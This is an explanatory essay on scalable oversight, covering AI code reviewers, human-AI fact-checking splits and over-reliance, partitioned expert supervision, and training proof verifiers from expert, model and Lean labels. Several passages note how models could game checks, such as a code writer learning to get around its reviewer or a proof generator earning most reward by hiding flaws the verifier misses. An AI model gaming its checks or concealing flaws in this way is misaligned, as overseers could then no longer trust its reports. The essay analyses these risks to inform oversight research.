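OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented GPT-5-Codex, a model trained specifically to review code as well as write it. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given a short program in isolation, GPT-5-Codex can explore a whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI recommended it as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for people.

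Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for precision. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 22% chance of being right. If the flaw is a typo that would take only four minutes to fix later, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

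By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing model share an underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots, and the code-writing model might learn to get around the reviewer's checks. When the code-writing model had written the entire pull request, the reviewer's comments led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% when people had written it. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but note that the two sets of pull requests differ in other ways.

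Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes several AI agents that search for bugs in parallel and then check the findings to remove false ones. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, although some unmarked findings may also be wrong. At that time, a person had to approve every change.

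Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and by October 2026 people had a smaller role in reviewing it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a program that estimates the risk of each change and sets the number of people who must approve it at zero, one or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Between June and September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later undid fell by more than 40%. The team was also changing other safeguards, so AI review may explain only part of this.

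*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure of what AI reviewers miss. Its dataset contains 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people eventually found, half during the original review and half only after the change was in use. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

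The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that the original review missed, which suggests that it would have added a lot to the human reviewers' work. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. People who read the code themselves could therefore still increase the number of bugs found, unlike the contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments. The AI reviewers did much worse on private company code, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines.

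## Fact-checking shared between people and an AI rater

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews made them more precise but found no more bugs than the critic did alone. Another way to combine people and AI is to let the AI decide the cases it is sure about and have people decide the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task and compared the combined labels with those from people alone and from the AI alone.

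### Checking 1,918 sentences

The test sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical item would be an answer about why some lakes are green, with one sentence to check, such as the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each of the 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct.

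The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by skilled people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was judged accurate.

The researchers ran this rater 50 times on each sentence and threw out the outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 30 of 33 outputs give the same verdict, the confidence is 91%, and if 20 do, it is 61%. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

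The human raters were 475 people from the online platform Prolific, which had not screened them for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web but at first saw nothing from the AI. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 human ratings.

The researchers combined the two by keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the human raters' majority verdict otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, 15% of the total, to people.

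| Who decides | Sentences rated correctly |
|---|---|
| A single human rater | 75.1% |
| The majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the majority of human raters | 89.3% |
| The same, with the human raters shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Both combinations did better than either the people or the AI alone, which makes this a case of complementarity. The better combination had an error rate of 8.7%, compared with 12.3% for the AI alone.

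### Where the gain comes from

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a general formula for the accuracy of such a split:

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the AI keeps, a is its accuracy on those cases, and h is people's accuracy on the others.

The 89.3% comes from using the human majority's verdicts on the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, or about 1,682. It was right on only 60.5% of the 280, or about 169, which leaves about 1,513 correct verdicts on the other 1,638 (92.4%). The human majority was right on 71.3% of the 280, or about 200. Adding 1,513 and 200 gives about 1,713 correct verdicts out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

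People therefore added about 30 correct verdicts. They were much less accurate than the AI overall, but almost 11 points more accurate on the sentences where its repeated attempts disagreed. This can happen only if the AI has low confidence on sentences it often gets wrong and people don't find those sentences equally hard. Xu and colleagues used a similar rule and saw almost no gain over the AI alone.

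Two AI systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well their confidence predicts their errors. Chatrath and colleagues had 16 systems audit 750 clinical cases, for example to decide whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These shares depend on an assumption about how often the reviewers would be right.

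The DeepMind result probably overstates the benefit of the split a little, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they report the accuracy. However, a range of cutoffs below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone. The answer key may also favor people. If trained and untrained people tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct, and the AI's answers are marked wrong when it avoids them.

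### Why voting helped so little

If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, even with slightly more than five ratings per sentence. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote, which is still well below 89.6%.

This is partly because some sentences are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the sentences and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter. Their average is still 75%, but a majority of five would be right on 99% of the easy sentences and only 16% of the hard ones, or 78% overall.

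Raters can also share errors without talking to each other. If the first search result for a claim is out of date, many of them will read it and reach the same wrong conclusion. The scoring rules also made the vote somewhat less accurate, because a tie always counted as "inaccurate".

The shortfall persisted after the raters improved. In a later round, single raters were right 82.7% of the time, and a majority vote of three or four raters was right 85.8% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 92% of the time.

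### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with sentences on which its confidence was low. The answer was not obvious, because people were already better than the AI on these sentences. The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups judged the 280 sentences correctly.

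| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, following it on sentences they would more often have judged correctly alone. The gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the small overall improvement was not statistically significant. Only the group that saw search results and quotations did significantly better than the unaided group.

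A rater who sees the AI's verdict can finish the task without working through the evidence. Adding the AI's reasoning or confidence score made the verdict look well founded, and raters who saw either one with the verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. When raters saw the verdict alone, the drop was smaller and could have been chance. The confidence score was low for all of these sentences, but it did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts.

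Quotations save raters the work of finding good sources but let them draw their own conclusions. The quotations may also be good even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right passage and misread it. Selecting quotations seems to have helped, since raters who saw only the unfiltered search results did about as well as those who saw nothing (68.7%).

Other attempts to prevent over-reliance did not work. Every group with AI help had read warnings that the output could be misleading. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's verdicts relied on them as much as before. Another group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more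 accurate than unaided raters, perhaps because they ignored the long text.

The way the researchers split the work made over-reliance more harmful. A rater who copied the AI would be right 87.7% of the time across the whole test set, but 60.5% of the time on the sentences sent to people, because the rule chose sentences the AI was uncertain about. A developer who tests an assistant on all cases may therefore choose one that does harm on the cases people handle.

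### Help that stops helping

The groups in this test were too small for a useful majority vote on each sentence. To get more ratings, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotations and let everyone from the earlier rounds take part. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%, or about 237. Adding the AI's 1,513 correct verdicts on the other sentences gives 1,750 correct out of 1,918, which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

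The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence, because many of the people behind the 91.3% had practiced the task, while those behind the 89.3% were new to it.

A later round compared practiced raters with and without help. At the same cutoff, showing raters the evidence barely changed the combination's accuracy, from 90.3% to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and the combination's accuracy to 88.9%.

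Beginners may have needed the AI mainly to find good sources, which practiced raters could do themselves. Following the AI's verdict also does more harm as people improve, because the judgment they give up is better. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the help to the people who use it. Splitting the work between people and the AI still helped, since even the practiced raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low.

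The researchers did not train a model on the combined labels. The best combination mislabeled about 168 sentences. The AI was confident about roughly 125 of these, so no person had looked at them. More help for the raters cannot correct those errors, and a new model trained on the labels could learn them.

### How unusual the result is

People working with an AI that is better than they are usually do worse than the AI would alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, but the result depended on which was better. Teams scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone when the people were better, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

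The type of task also mattered. Teams fell short by 0.27 when they had to choose among fixed options, as in fact-checking. They were 0.19 ahead when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, but this gain comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Fact-checking with a superior AI thus combines two conditions in which teams tend to do badly. The DeepMind split avoids the problem by finding a group of sentences that people judge better than the AI does. It also uses a fixed rule, rather than a person, to decide whose verdict counts. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice, so the result depended on that person knowing when to overrule the AI.

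Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) also describes disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

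Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This fits the DeepMind result, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### When a better AI makes the team worse

People can also respond to a better AI by putting in less effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this outweighs the AI's improvement.

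In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, C, to spend on projects. Each project takes a setup time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). The number s measures the size of the AI, and α measures how much size helps on this kind of task. The worker then spends a time t reviewing the result. If the AI has failed, the review fixes the project with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

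(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses the review time that would be best if the guess were right.

Suppose the worker has 100 hours and setup takes one hour. Without AI, the best choice is to spend about 69 minutes on each project after setup, which yields 31.8 successes. Now suppose the worker believes α to be about three times its true value:

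| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker believes | Review per project | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 69 minutes | 31.8 |
| 10% | 28% | 39 minutes | 32.1 |
| 20% | 50% | None | 20.0 |

The second AI is twice as good as the first, but because of it, the worker believes that review is no longer worth the time. The worker starts 100 projects, and 80 of them fail. A worker who knew that this AI succeeds only 20% of the time would review each project for about 49 minutes and complete 35.6 projects.

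Qi and Wang prove that if people overrate the AI by a large enough factor, a better AI lowers the team's output over some range of AI quality, and at some point the team does worse than people would without AI. If people judge the AI correctly or underrate it, a better AI never lowers the output, but people who underrate it gain less because they spend too long on review.

This result is theoretical, and Qi and Wang did not test it on real workers. The model overstates the AI's value in one respect, because it assumes that a wrong AI answer never misleads the worker. The DeepMind raters who saw the AI's verdicts did worse on some sentences than they would have without them. On the other hand, the model assumes that the worker spends the same time on every project, while a rule that sends people only the doubtful cases would let them review those more thoroughly.

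### Experts who can only rule answers out

The DeepMind researchers could measure all these effects because trained fact-checkers could work out the right answers. But some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. For these, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose using specialists' partial knowledge. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may be able to say that the problem is not heart disease.

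Suppose a question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. The researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that person's field. A yes gives the question an ordinary label, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the researchers pick the specialist at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

This is enough to estimate how often a model is right, even though nobody knows the correct answers. A model that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out answer. A model that answers incorrectly has picked one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that it is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). If r is the rate at which the model picks the ruled-out answer, then r = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1), and therefore

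accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r

Suppose specialists have ruled out one of five diagnoses in each of 1,000 cases, and a model picks the ruled-out diagnosis in 60 of them. Then r is 0.06, and the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06, or 76%.

Each answer carries less information than an ordinary label, so the estimate is noisier and needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many labels to be equally precise. That is about five times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they used a model to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The model's accuracy was 19% when estimated from ordinary labels and 11% when estimated from ruled-out answers, with a typical error of about 16 points.

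The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists could choose which answer to rule out, they might pick the most tempting wrong one. A model that is drawn to the same wrong answers would then give the ruled-out answer more often than the formula assumes, and its estimated accuracy would be too low.

Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out answers as a training signal, without changing any model's weights. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, searched for better workflows, which are sequences of instructions and model calls for answering a question. The programs tested workflows on about 100 questions and rated them only by how well they avoided the ruled-out answers. On new questions, the best workflows scored 47.2% on graduate-level science, 88.1% on mathematics and 68.9% on sorting medical abstracts by disease. Both programs found workflows that beat the hand-designed ones on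 all three tests.

The comparison somewhat favors the two programs, because Yin and colleagues ran each search twice and reported the better result. One run used the plain rate of avoiding ruled-out answers, and the other used the accuracy from the formula. The choice made a large difference for ADAS. In science, it scored 47.2% with the plain rate and 42.4% with the formula, but on medical abstracts it scored 61.6% with the plain rate and 67.8% with the formula. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the formula magnifying noise. But the formula rescales every workflow's score in the same way, so it cannot change which of two workflows ranks higher on the same labels. Some of the difference may be due to luck in the search.

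No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out answers from existing answer keys, so the correct answer was never ruled out. Real specialists will sometimes rule it out, and the formula multiplies the effect of such errors. In the example with five diagnoses, if specialists ruled out the correct one in 1% of cases, the model's estimated accuracy would fall by about three points.

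## Grading mathematical proofs: from expert scores to automatic labels

The Chinese company DeepSeek used labels for mathematical proofs to train new models, which was never done with DeepMind's fact-checking labels or the code reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with scores that experts gave to proofs. They trained one model to grade as the experts did and another to write proofs that earn good grades. By the end, the grading model produced the labels for its own further training.

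Developers often train models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This does not work for proofs, because the problem usually states the conclusion and the task is to justify it. Even when there is a final answer, a model can reach it through bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still wrote many invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious errors. Such models have little or no generation-verification gap, so they can learn little about writing better proofs from their own judgments.

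### A verifier that learns from experts

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs and revise them several times. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0.

The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution, lists any flaws and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier receives

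reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the expert gave a proof a score of 0, the verifier receives a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1.

This reward ignores the list of flaws. A verifier could reject a bad proof because of an error it had invented, miss the real error and still earn the full reward. OpenAI's contractors could check whether a critique mentioned the bug they had inserted, but nobody had planted the errors in these proofs. DeepSeek therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

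reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's score for the analysis

Now a correct score with a worthless explanation gets no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

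### Rewarding a model for admitting flaws

DeepSeek next trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as its reward. The generator could repair flaws that the verifier pointed out. But when it had to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The researchers therefore had it add a self-assessment to every proof and rewarded both parts:

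reward = 0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment

The self-assessment score is again a product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's, and the second is the quality of the written analysis. The table shows the most the generator can earn in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
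|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the generator earns the most by correctly predicting the verifier's score. Reporting a fatal flaw earns 0.24, much less than a correct proof earns. The reward therefore favors finding and repairing flaws before finishing.

The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. If the generator notices a flaw that the verifier will overlook, it gets the highest reward by giving itself a score of 1 and not mentioning the flaw.

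### From assisted experts to automatic labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the verifier could miss them in a single pass. The verifier most needed training on proofs with such errors, but experts took a long time to label those proofs.

DeepSeek first helped the experts by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing them the flaws it reported. As with CriticGPT's comments, deciding whether a reported flaw is real is easier than finding it. DeepSeek then used the labels that the experts and the verifier produced together to train the next verifier.

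The researchers then noticed that the experts were now doing the meta-verifier's job, so a model could take it over. The automatic procedure has four steps:

1. The verifier analyzes the proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
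4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no number.

Repetition can make a weak verifier much more thorough. Suppose one pass finds a certain flaw 30% of the time. If the passes are independent, the chance that all 16 passes miss it is 0.7¹⁶, or 0.3%, so at least one finds it 99.7% of the time. If the procedure needs two valid analyses (k = 2), it catches the flaw 97.4% of the time. In another 2.3% of cases, only one pass finds the flaw, and the proof is set aside instead of getting a wrong label.

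False alarms add up in the same way. If each pass wrongly reports a flaw in a sound proof 5% of the time, 16 passes will raise at least one false alarm on 56% of sound proofs. If the meta-verifier rejects nine out of ten false alarms, the share falls to about 8%. Without this second check, running many passes would reject too many sound proofs to be useful.

This is amplification and distillation again, with copies of a model in place of the person. DeepSeek used it to try to keep the verifier ahead of the generator as both improved, but two automatic rounds are too few to show how long this can continue.

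### When every pass misses the same flaw

The 99.7% figure assumes that the passes are independent. But a 30% success rate could also be an average over two equally common kinds of flaws, one that the verifier finds 60% of the time and one that it never finds. Sixteen passes would then catch nearly all of the first kind and none of the second, or about 50% of all flaws, and more passes would not help.

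Proofs with the second kind of flaw would receive a score of 1. The verifier would then train on them as examples of rigorous work, and the generator would earn full reward for repeating the mistake.

DeepSeek's design makes shared blind spots likely because one model learned both to verify proofs and to assess those verifications, and the generator started each round as a copy of the verifier. Experts can still find a blind spot by checking a sample of the automatic labels, but only if they look for flaws the verifier did not report, which is the slow work the procedure was meant to avoid.

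### The results and who graded them

The finished generator can write a proof, criticize it and write a better one. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek had it write 64 proofs and analyze each one 64 times. DeepSeek then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported a flaw, and the generator wrote a new proof from each of the 512 pairs. This selection and rewriting continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

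| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American competition for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO gold-medal model on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Experts |
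| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Proofs improve with more rounds of revision | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The best human score on Putnam 2024 was 90. Comparing it with the model's score is only a rough guide, because the contestants had six hours for all 12 problems and could not write hundreds of drafts of each solution. DeepSeek's experts, not the competition's graders, marked the model's work. The problems had also been public for about a year, so the model may have seen solutions to some of them in pretraining.

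The results graded by the verifier are weaker evidence because DeepSeek had trained its generator, but not the rival models, to get high scores from this verifier. The generator would have an advantage even if its proofs were no better.

When the model did not fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. So on these problems the model could recognize a bad proof even when it could not write a good one. DeepSeek had set out to create this gap between checking proofs and writing them.

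After training on the improved signal, the generator did well when experts graded its proofs. But the paper does not compare it with a generator trained only on the experts' labels, so it is unclear how much the automatic labels added. The paper also does not show that the verifier grades better than the experts, since their grades were the standard it was judged against.

### Labels from models that agree

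*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method to label proofs. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed.

Models can agree on a wrong answer, so people checked samples. The researchers sorted the proofs into groups by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the instructions it had followed. Proofs from the same group tend to contain similar errors. In each group, people checked up to about 2.5% of the proofs in three stages, and the models had to match their judgments at least 75%, then 80%, then 90% of the time. The researchers threw out any group that failed a stage.

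Eighteen of the 30 groups passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The audits took less than 100 hours, while the researchers estimate that labeling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The final set had 20,904 examples, about 15,000 of them labeled by the models. The rest were mostly human-written proofs and deliberately worthless answers. If the average agreement holds throughout, roughly 860 of the models' labels are wrong.

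The researchers then trained verifiers of three sizes and tested them on 238 proofs that people had labeled. Training raised the accuracy of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4%, and that of the smallest, with eight billion, from 71.6% to 76.8%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.5% on the same proofs, so even the smallest verifier outscored two of the three models that had supplied its labels. The chess networks surpassed the players they imitated in a similar way. Here, requiring the judges to be unanimous removed many of their individual errors before training began. On another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.7%, ahead of the largest verifier at 81.3%.

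Requiring unanimity also removes the proofs the judges disagree on, which are often the hardest to grade. The smallest verifier was still too lenient. Its results on different kinds of errors imply that it rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs in the main test.

Variety in the training data mattered a lot. When the researchers removed most of the different ways of generating proofs, the smallest verifier's accuracy fell to 69.9%, below its accuracy before training. This verifier also trained on less than a third as much data, though for the same number of steps.

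Yang and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict, correct or incorrect, so a model that guessed would be rewarded about half the time. Some verifiers began to produce repetitive or broken reasoning, and training reinforced it whenever it happened to end in the right verdict. They added a model that withheld the reward if the text was garbled. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this model did not check whether the mathematical criticisms were true.

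### Labels from a proof checker

Mathematics also offers a signal that does not depend on anyone's judgment of the argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

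A model that writes its proofs in Lean can train directly on whether Lean accepts them. Shao and colleagues note that one such system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as their own model did. But people write most mathematics in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language. They had Claude models prove about 17,800 theorems in numbered steps, writing each step both as a sentence and as Lean code. The models never saw Lean's response. If they had, they would have repaired their mistakes and left no genuine errors to learn from. Lean then checked the steps in order, and the researchers labeled the steps before the first failure "correct" and the failed step and all later steps "incorrect".

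For example, in a six-step group theory proof, step 5 assumed without justification that a certain operation leaves an element unchanged. Lean rejected that step, so steps 1 to 4 counted as correct and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect.

A step can also fail because the Lean code is badly written, even when the mathematics is correct. The researchers therefore used another model call to read the error message, try once to repair the code, and classify the failure. The same call checked that the code matched the meaning of the sentences. After filtering, they had 10,634 proofs with 152,005 steps, all labeled automatically.

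They trained a verifier with four billion parameters on the sentences and labels, without the code. For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short solutions. Higher scores in the table are better, but each test uses its own measure.

| Test | Before training | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
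| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Each kind of label has an advantage on one of these tests. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same procedure as the Lean labels, while ProcessBench uses short solutions like those in PRM800K and is less strict about missing justifications. The Lean labels also did better on the other three tests, but this does not prove that they are more accurate than people's labels, because the two sets label different kinds of text. A verifier for long proofs may learn more from proofs than from short solutions.

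The gain was also small in a more practical test, which was to pick a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem. The verifier succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

Training the model to solve problems did not make it better at judging proofs. The researchers trained another copy of the model only to get final answers right, and its success rate on final-answer problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. But its score on LeanPRM-Bench was 48.3, almost the same as before training.

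Many of the Lean labels are wrong, and nearly all of the errors mark sound mathematics as incorrect. In an early audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues traced much of this mislabeling to failures of the code and removed the kinds of failure where mislabeling was most common. In each of the two largest kinds that remained, Opus still considered 13 of 30 failed steps sound. Lean had correctly rejected the code for these steps, but a model had wrongly attributed the failures to the mathematics. Turning Lean's verdict into a label for a sentence therefore requires judgment, even though the verdict itself does not.

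The benchmark also hints at how much strong models' errors overlap. Four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each labeled between 72% and 80% of the benchmark's 200 proofs correctly. If their errors had been independent, all four would have failed together on about one proof at most, but they failed together on 26. All four may have overlooked flaws in these proofs, or the benchmark may have labeled the proofs wrongly. In the first case, adding more AI judges would not help much, and in the second, the judges would be right to disagree with the label.

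### A proof too long to read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) that he had found with the company's model Claude. Nobody could have graded it by reading it, as DeepSeek's experts did with the proofs they scored.

Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he started from two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

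Alpöge released the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten pages an hour, a person would need more than 12 years of full-time work to read them once. An independent program checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

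Within a day, Lean's community certified that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

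Using several checkers guards against a shared blind spot, much as using several judges does. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. But a checker applies fixed rules rather than judging whether an argument is convincing, so a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every checker used.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily this goes wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n of at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

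An expert would spot this error at once, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem that needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

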